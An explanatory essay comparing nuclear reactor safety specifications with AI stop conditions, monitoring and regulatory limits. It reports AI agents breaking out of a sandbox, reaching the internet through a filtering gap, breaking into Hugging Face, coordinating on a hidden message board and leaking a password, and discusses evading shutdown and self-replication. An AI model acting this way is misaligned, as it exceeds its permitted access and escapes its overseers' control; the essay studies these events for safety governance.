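The nuclear industry has persuaded the regulator to extend some of these repair deadlines. For reactors built by Combustion Engineering, the NRC offered to extend the deadline for one train of containment sprays from 72 hours to seven days. These sprays cool the air inside the reactor building after an accident. The Federal Register (2006) describes a related proposal for faults that had required an urgent shutdown, which would let plants first keep running for a period based on the estimated risk. Some plants may now calculate a repair deadline from their condition on the day, up to 30 days.

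The calculation behind such changes is simple in outline. Suppose an accident that needs the sprays happens once in 1,000 years, and the remaining train fails to start 1% of the time. The chance that both happen during a repair is:

72 hours: 3/365 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = about 1 in 12 million

seven days: 7/365 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = about 1 in 5 million

Both figures are tiny, and shutdowns and rushed repairs carry their own risks, so an engineer could reasonably prefer the longer deadline.

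Critics distrust the inputs to these calculations. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in 2000 that plants' risk studies assumed away design errors and ageing, among other things, and were too incomplete to justify relaxing safety rules. For example, the 1% chance that the second train fails may be too low. If the first train failed because someone used the wrong lubricant, the second may contain it too, and its chance of failing might then be 30%. That would raise the seven-day risk to about 1 in 170,000. For emergency diesel generators, the standard specifications address this by requiring operators to check, typically within 24 hours, that the other generator doesn't have the same fault.

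Allowing more time for repairs can also lead a company to use time meant for unexpected failures to take backup equipment out of service on purpose. Three days is barely enough for an urgent repair, but a week is enough to schedule routine maintenance while the plant keeps earning money.

The worst known case of a relaxed deadline came in late 2001, when the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run for about six weeks past the date by which it had wanted the plant to shut down and check for cracks. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare the company expense. The lining held, but the case shows that a regulator can extend a deadline under commercial pressure even when it has the power to enforce it.

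### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

AI developers have only recently begun to stop work for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's pause that summer to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level.

Straight after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, and cleared them for restart one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced this on 18 August.

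Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements. Part of this pause followed from OpenAI's published rule on safeguards for models at the Critical level while they are still in development. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold for that level, the first model it had placed there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

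Some restart conditions were more precise than others. A paused Astra job could resume once staff had moved it to an environment that met the new security standard, a condition someone can check. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted smaller training runs to validate its safeguards and provide "more evidence of alignment", but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI also changed its monitoring, which had covered only the work it considered riskiest. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. The new monitors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

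If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 30-minute limit is very close to a nuclear completion time. The rule also rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the activity.

### The pause in September

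The next test came within five weeks, on 20 September, when an internal research model was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to work offline, with a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that when its search tool returned irrelevant results, the model wrote code to query other search engines directly. Those requests failed, but the model later found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot.

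TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. An escape to the internet should presumably be a top-priority alert. If this one was, the staff took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI had allowed in August.

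OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, although no capability threshold required it. The company explained that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the assumption was false, the safety case no longer supported continuing. This reasoning resembles the nuclear rule on pressure, where the limit is whatever the safety analysis assumed.

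Before training could restart, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more adversarial testing. Training resumed on 1 October. The model that escaped did not return to training, and OpenAI planned a fresh run in its place.

The extra testing was worth requiring because repairing the one known gap would have left others open. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack the training environment, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no internet access, and IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that this will continue until safeguards justify wider access.

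OpenAI itself made both decisions to stop and both decisions to restart. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. By contrast, a reactor operator that exceeds a safety limit has to persuade someone outside the company before restarting.

Outsiders have since gained some access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, who will examine its safeguards for models in training and internal use. Apollo Research, one of the four, is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they will have less access than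 employees, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access. The assessors' job is to investigate and report, so they have less power than the NRC, which can keep a reactor shut.

### A halt in 35 seconds

In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room to replace the kind of shutdown that had failed. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identity number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number is still authorised. A halt order cancels the authorisation, but it can take up to 35 seconds to have full effect because the software stores recent results to avoid checking with Control Room every time.

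The design has two good features, which OpenAI's *Control Room* presents as deliberate choices. The stop doesn't depend on the research job's own code, which thousands of researchers write and change. And if the Control Room system itself breaks down, no job gets any output, so its failure also leads to a stop.

However, the 35 seconds cover only the last step. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that they start when the halt order arrives, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. In September, with an alert after 15 minutes and a full 30-minute investigation, the run would have stopped about 45 minutes after the escape. That is much better than nearly three hours, but a faster halt system would hardly shorten those 45 minutes.

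Whether 45 minutes is fast enough depends on the harm. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to respond before the break-in, although a replay of a known incident is an easier test than a new one. In September, however, the limit was the internet connection itself, and the model had already crossed it when the alarm sounded.

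A nuclear engineer would set the automatic shutdown to trigger earlier. The model's direct requests to search engines failed before it found the gap in the barrier, so a system that stopped any job after such a request would have acted while the barrier still held. It would also stop many harmless jobs, because ordinary programs often try to contact the internet. OpenAI would therefore have to learn which failed attempts justify stopping a job.

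OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out these measures in three stages, research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review before internal use matters because staff may then connect the model to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring.

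OpenAI thus has a rough version of each nuclear part, at least for training:

| Part | Nuclear example | Closest equivalent at OpenAI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Pressure of 2,735 psig | No live internet access in frontier training | OpenAI can change the limit itself |
| Trip | Shutdown at about 2,385 psig | Automatic stop when a model reaches the internet | It acts at the limit, with no margin |
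| Clock | 72 hours to repair a pump | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | It covers alarms, not broken safeguards |
| Surveillance test | Regular pump tests | Continual attacks on the containment by OpenAI's strongest models | A search for new holes, not a fixed pass mark |
| Restart | The NRC must agree | OpenAI judges that it has met its conditions | No outside permission |

Continual testing may be the strongest of these. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said that thousands of researchers build and modify the training environments. A containment test from last month may therefore have been run on an environment that no longer exists.

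The weakest part is the safety analysis, which should come first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and says AI developers probably can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

### Stop conditions elsewhere

Other developers have published less about when they would stop. After OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. This may be a sensible precaution, but without a stated trigger, outsiders can't predict the next delay. Anthropic's written commitments to delay depend largely on what its competitors do.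 Google DeepMind ties its reviews mainly to launches, and Meta has replaced its promise to "stop development" with a reference to a table of measures.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. That ability is necessary, but the September run continued for hours even though OpenAI was able to stop it. A law would also have to say when a company must use it.

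Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but that he named neither an initial value nor a date. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. The proposal's condition for continuing is more promising because it requires a working safeguard, just as a reactor with a failed pump can restart only after the pump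 is repaired.

### An AI specification in the nuclear form

This example specification uses invented numbers. It covers the AI system that spent an hour without its filter, which still receives 500 dangerous requests an hour. The system still complies with 200 per 1,000 when unfiltered and 4 per 1,000 in normal operation, but it now has two filters, and either one alone keeps the rate to 8 per 1,000. The safety limit is still 10 per 1,000 in any hour, or five dangerous answers. The operating condition is that both filters work whenever the public can use the system.

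| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One filter is not working | Repair it and test it | 24 hours |
| B. The repair is late | Refuse all questions about biology and chemistry | 1 hour after the deadline |
| | Admit only vetted users | 6 hours after the deadline |
| C. Neither filter is working | Cut off all output automatically | 30 seconds |
| D. The system has exceeded the safety limit | Close it, and keep it closed until the regulator agrees to a restart | 30 seconds to close, 24 hours to report |

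| Test | Interval |
|---|---|
| Send known dangerous requests to each filter by every route that customers use | 6 hours |
| Disable both filters on a test copy and time the cut-off | 1 month |

The 30 seconds follow from the limit. If one filter is already under repair, the system gives about four dangerous answers an hour, so the limit allows only one more. With neither filter working, it would give one about every 36 seconds. OpenAI's 35-second halt would be barely fast enough, and only if the order came the moment the second filter failed.

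The test interval determines how long a fault can stay hidden. If a filter broke just after a test, the fault could go unnoticed for six hours. With another 24 hours for the repair, the system could be without its backup for 30 hours. The next test would have revealed Anthropic's eleven-month gap if the test requests took the affected route.

A set repair time spares the developer from treating every fault as an emergency, without leaving the public to rely on the developer's judgement when a fault occurs. But 24 hours is harder to justify for a filter than 72 hours for a pump. A spare pump is needed only in an accident, so its absence usually causes no harm, whereas a filter works on every request. Running on one filter for a day would result in about 96 dangerous answers instead of 48, even though the system never exceeded its limit. If those answers could help someone make a weapon, the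 repair time should be much shorter, or the developer should restrict the system at once.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Nuclear specifications rely on the reactor having a safer state to go to. After a shutdown, the fuel still produces heat and needs cooling for a long time, but engineers know how much heat and for how long. Stopping an AI model can leave behind harm that nobody has measured. Stopping it doesn't undo the release of instructions that a user has already copied, or of a password that an agent has posted in public, as one of OpenAI's agents did. Control Room stops a model's output but may leave the research job running, so code that the model wrote earlier could continue to act. A stop procedure for AI agents should therefore also cancel their passwords, halt their programs and trace what they changed.

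Some releases can't be stopped. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, Altman said that nobody could recall the weights once they were out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. A deadline for stopping the model can't help after that, so all the conditions and tests must be met before the release. The same applies to a hosted model if somebody steals its weights.

Unlike a pump, an AI model may also try to pass its test or to keep running after an operator switches it off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop an AI system designed to evade them. A developer can investigate this on an isolated copy of the system by telling a model to keep its own job running after a halt order. If the model succeeds, the developer has found a fault to repair. If it fails, the result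 applies only to that model and that version of the halt system, so the developer has to repeat the test when either changes.

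## Whether AI safety limits should be absolute

The example specification for an AI system with two filters permits up to five dangerous answers an hour. That might be tolerable if the answers explain how to pick a lock, but not if they explain how to make a pandemic virus. For the worst harms, some researchers and campaigners want a limit of zero. Others want a regulator to specify a small tolerated probability. Still others think nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to set numerical limits, so the law should require developers to manage the risk carefully and justify their decisions.

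### Limits of zero

In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", or bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Its examples of what could be banned include letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons and releasing cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the campaign doesn't endorse a particular list.

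The main argument for such limits is that some harms can't be undone. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory, warns that people may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes with AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, adds that fines and criminal penalties can't deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. It therefore calls for developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the limits.

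The essay also argues that statistical error bounds are not enough, because people search for ways around safeguards deliberately rather than finding them by chance. Suppose a model blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests in nine languages and 60% in a tenth. Its average is 95.9%, but an attacker who can use a translation program will choose the tenth language. Similarly, an average over time hides an hour in which the model blocks far fewer requests.

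No developer can show that a current model meets a limit of zero. The essay accepts this, and predicts that many developers of systems based on large language models could not prove compliance and that a full analysis would probably show that the systems will cross the red line. It argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, and that developers who can't reach it should redesign their systems. This position is consistent, but a regulator who adopted it for every red line would have to ban many existing products or leave the rule unenforced.

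Some researchers hope to avoid this choice with mathematical proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing AI risk, describes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build systems with formal guarantees covering the training process, the code and the hardware. According to the paper, few such guarantees exist for the most capable models. The most common proofs in this area show that a model's output won't change if its input is altered slightly. Proving that a model will never help make a weapon is much harder, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "help".

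Absolute limits are most practical when they restrict what an AI system may control, because facts about a model's surroundings, such as its computer having no connection to a weapons system, are easier to prove than facts about its output. According to the campaign, the United States and China have already agreed not to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. A government can keep that promise by leaving the decision to people, without having to predict what any model will write.

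A limit of zero can also mean that any occurrence counts as a violation, without requiring the developer to prove that the probability is zero. The OECD essay compares red lines to nuclear safety, where operators must prove that the probability of failure is extraordinarily low, though still above zero. A regulator could likewise allow a model's release after the developer had shown that a forbidden event was extremely unlikely, and still treat the event as a violation if it happened.

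### Few red lines in law

Governments have written many AI prohibitions, but few address the gravest harms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 127 prohibitions in jurisdictions that include the EU but not the United States or China. Of these, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. One covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and none covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks. None defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Fifty-six percent don't specify who would notice a breach, so even an absolute ban might go unenforced.

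Political support for international rules grew in September 2026. UN rights chief Volker Türk called for international red lines on AI at the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, 22 leaders called for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). Their statement is non-binding and sets no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but the United States opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*).

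Countries could use trade to enforce red lines without a global regulator. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a group of leading AI scientists, proposes that countries get access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their domestic rules meet a common standard.

### A tolerated probability

People who favour statistical limits point out that every complex system sometimes fails. Other dangerous industries have accepted this and set limits on how often failures may happen. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, explain that US nuclear operators must keep the risk of damage to a reactor core below one in 10,000 per year of operation, and the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million.

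*Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators set similar figures for AI and require each developer to prove that it meets them. Its illustrative figures are one in 100,000 for biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, one in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and one in 1,000 for a severe economic shock.

The paper doesn't specify whether these probabilities apply per year, per model or per developer, and the total risk depends heavily on the answer. If each of a dozen developers had a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be about one in 830. If the limit applied to each model and every developer released four a year, the chance would be about one in 210.

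OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't attach a probability to it. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework a score of 10% on the criterion that requires one.

A limit on probability alone can also permit a very bad worst case. A one in 100,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is an expected 0.01 deaths, while the same chance of killing a billion is an expected 10,000. A regulator could respond by making the permitted probability fall as the number of deaths, N, rises:

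permitted probability per year of killing N or more people = 0.001/N²

This statistical limit permits a one in 100,000 chance of killing ten people, a one in a billion chance of killing 1,000, and a one in a quadrillion chance of killing a million. Nobody can tell a risk of one in a quadrillion from one in a billion, so for the largest harms a statistical limit amounts to a ban, and nobody can prove that a developer has complied with it.

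Limiting the damage from each failure works better. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, proposed that AI systems should be "boundable". Developers would have to guarantee that failures stay either below a stated probability or within predictable limits, in the way that we can be sure a stranger will run slower than 100 km/h without knowing their exact speed. Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 payments a day, gets one in 1,000 wrong, and can't pay more than $500 at a time. It will lose at most about $5,000 on an average day. Without the cap, the same error rate could bankrupt its owner. It is therefore reasonable to tolerate some rate of failure when something limits the harm from each one, but nothing does when an AI gives someone instructions that could start a pandemic.

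A tolerated failure rate should also cover only failures the developer doesn't know about. If a tester reports a phrase that always defeats the filter, the developer shouldn't be able to leave the flaw unrepaired because few people use the phrase. The law could set a deadline for the repair, as nuclear rules do for a broken pump.

### Procedures instead of numbers

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that fixed limits are unrealistic for AI as a whole. A guardrail works on a road because engineers know where the road goes, but AI is a varied set of technologies that change quickly and that people keep putting to new uses. They would instead require companies to run their own risk management systems, with people overseeing every stage of development, much as a dog owner holds a leash.

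Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable, which would not end discrimination because a model can learn to discriminate by using zip codes. This is a good argument against regulating a model's inputs, but not against limiting its results, such as the difference between two groups' rejection rates. Coglianese and Crum do accept performance tests for narrow products such as AI-assisted car brakes. Their doubts are strongest for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

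*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a required test procedure. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they adapt less easily, go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, and urgently building up regulators' expertise so that the law can become more specific over time.

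That advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-based approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. One is that regulators have limited expertise and information, which still seems right for the EU AI Office, which began enforcement with 36 evaluators. Another is that many safety practices are new, which is less true of refusal tests and filters, because developers already measure and publish their failure rates. Schuett and colleagues also say the right degree of detail can differ between requirements, so a law could set numerical limits for filters now and rely on principles for loss of control.

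Principles usually leave the developer to make a safety case for its system. Engineers traditionally base a safety case on a fixed design and the known ways it can fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a company that builds on another company's model may not control when it changes. There is also often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that a system is no worse than an existing one.

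European transport regulators also accept comparisons of this kind, but AI developers use different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors'. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each model is only slightly riskier than the last but the total risk keeps rising. A process duty should therefore require comparison with both a fixed baseline and the latest model.

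### Whether a developer can fail a process duty

A bad safety case counts as a failure by the developer only if someone else can reject it. Britain's nuclear regulator reviews each operator's case, but AI developers often review their own. Anthropic now publishes roadmaps for its safety work, but describes their contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals." It will grade itself on these goals, and a poor grade is the only certain consequence of missing one. TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments in the same revision of its policy.

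Even a simple process duty can be impossible to breach. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents or set up a way to do so. Only six give a definite deadline, and 19 mention no consequence for failing to report. They note that a duty without a stated period has no point at which anyone can breach it. "Report promptly" could mean within a day or within a month, but a developer told to report within 72 hours is clearly in breach if it takes longer.

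A procedure can also be formally in place without protecting anyone. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her. The car had a human supervisor, who was allegedly watching television on her phone. An inspector who checked only that somebody was in the driver's seat would have found nothing wrong. Measuring how quickly supervisors took over in surprise tests would have revealed more, but that would again rely on a numerical measure.

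Process duties are still useful where there is no good measurement, as long as a developer can fail them. The law should set a date, specify what the developer has to show, and give an outside reviewer the power to refuse permission.

### When it pays not to look

GovAI reports that Anthropic gave another reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. These thresholds were triggers for action rather than limits of zero, and the incentive also depended on the company deciding for itself whether a model had reached them.

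A limit of zero can make this worse. If the limit is a maximum failure rate, more testing can help a good developer, because a longer record with few failures supports a stronger claim. But once a system with a limit of zero is in use, more monitoring can reveal a violation and can never offset one.

A regulator can correct this by charging for days without measurements. Let F be the fine for a day with a breach, p the chance of a breach that day, c the cost of measuring, and M the charge for not measuring. Measuring is cheaper for the developer if:

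p × F + c < M

With a $1 million fine, a 2% chance of a breach and a measuring cost of $5,000, the penalty for not measuring, M, has to be above $25,000 to make measuring cheaper. But a developer that expects breaches on half of all days would pay up to $505,000 to avoid measuring, and the regulator doesn't know how likely a given developer is to breach. The safest choice is to treat an unmeasured day as a breach and charge the full $1 million. Measuring is then cheaper unless the developer expects a breach on more than 99.5% of days.

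Companies have a reason to hide breaches if reported and concealed ones carry the same fine. If a regulator discovers one in ten concealed breaches and fines every breach it learns of $1 million, reporting a breach costs $1 million, while hiding one costs an average of $100,000. To make reporting less expensive than hiding, the regulator could reduce the fine for a reported breach to below $100,000 or raise the fine for a concealed one above $10 million. Either change affects only the penalty, so the limit can stay absolute. US judges already consider a polluter's good faith when they set penalties.

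A strict rule therefore doesn't have to punish developers who measure more or report honestly, but it will if it counts only the breaches that somebody finds.

### When the wording stops fitting the purpose

All three approaches rely on words or measurements that stand in for what lawmakers want. An imperfect rule of this kind can be worth having if it is clear enough. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50.

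Problems arise when technology or behaviour changes and a rule's wording no longer fits. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so they didn't break the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a better definition in 1979. In 1992 the US Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio recorders, expecting digital tape to become popular. Its definition left out music on computer hard drives, and a court later found that an early MP3 player was exempt.

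A ban on AI systems that copy themselves could fail in the same way. Without copying any files, a model might start more sessions of itself through its developer's ordinary service, or persuade another company's agent to continue its work. The OECD essay recommends listing clearly acceptable and clearly forbidden behaviour, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. It describes self-replication as easier to define than "power-seeking". For power-seeking, it tentatively suggests testing whether an action leaves the system much better able to reach its goals later. Read literally, this test could forbid an agent from installing a useful program.

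The misspecification article recommends avoiding such stand-ins where possible, stating the rule's purpose in its text, and reviewing and updating the rule often. A statement of purpose would help a regulator deal with conduct that follows the rule's wording but defeats its aim. It would also make the rule less predictable, which is a drawback for a prohibition with severe penalties. Frequent review is easier to defend, as long as developers can't use each review to remove a limit they are about to break.

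### Combining the approaches

A law could set absolute limits for a few harms that are irreversible and have no clear upper bound, and rate limits for failures that are frequent enough to count and whose damage people can usually repair. Where nobody has a good measurement, the law could require developers to publish an indicator and explain how they are managing the risk. The table sorts five parameters this way.

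| Parameter | Treatment | Reason | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable instructions for a biological weapon, given to an unauthorised person | Absolute limit | Nobody can take the instructions back, and the harm could be enormous | Where ordinary biology ends and weapons help begins |
| A model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control | Absolute limit | The developer may be unable to find and stop every copy | What counts as copying |
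| Leaks of personal data | Rate limit | Leaks are common enough to measure, and companies can often compensate people | For someone hiding from a violent partner, one leaked address may be fatal |
| Help with breaking into computers | Rate limit for ordinary targets, absolute limit for critical infrastructure | Many victims recover, and defenders need similar help | Whether the system can tell what the target is |
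| Acceleration of AI research by AI | Tracked indicator | No agreed measurement | Whether the danger is too great to wait for one |

The combined rule would be conjunctive, so a very low rate of data leaks would not buy permission for one set of weapon instructions.

Absolute limits are especially hard to set for cyberattacks. *Affirmative safety* gives national-security-level attacks the same limit of one in 100,000 as biological weapons, and the red lines campaign would ban the uncontrolled release of the most dangerous cyber agents. But a company's security team needs a model that can find flaws in the company's own network. An absolute limit could cover only targets such as power grids, but an attacker could evade it by describing a real power station as a training exercise. If the system can't reliably identify the target, the absolute limit should apply to access instead, so that only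 vetted users can use the most dangerous abilities.

The severity of the risk supports an absolute limit on the acceleration of AI research, but the difficulty of measuring that acceleration counts against one. In September 2026 two of the organisations behind the red lines campaign joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build more capable successors. If that process could lead to a permanent loss of control, it belongs in the same category as biological weapons. But the dispute over whether Anthropic's factor of 1.97 amounted to a doubling shows how hard it would be to enforce a numerical limit. For now, a regulator could track the overall pace and forbid a step that it can check, such as letting an AI system approve changes to its own monitors.

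A tracked indicator also needs a deadline for deciding whether to set a limit, or every difficult risk could end up being tracked instead of limited. For example, if an indicator doubled within a year, the regulator might have 60 days to set a limit or publish its reasons for not setting one. As measurements improved, parameters would move into the rate class, much as Schuett and colleagues expect principles to become rules.

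Developers would have an incentive to argue for the most lenient class. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies can game the definitions in classification schemes to reduce their regulatory burden. The regulator should therefore assign the classes, and a developer that wants a more lenient class should have to show that the harm is limited and reversible.

The red lines campaign also points out that harm to children from manipulative AI systems can be cumulative and hard to see at first. Under a rate limit, each manipulative message might count as minor and recoverable, but a child who receives a few every day for two years may suffer lasting damage. For parameters like this, the law would need a second limit on how much any one person receives over time.
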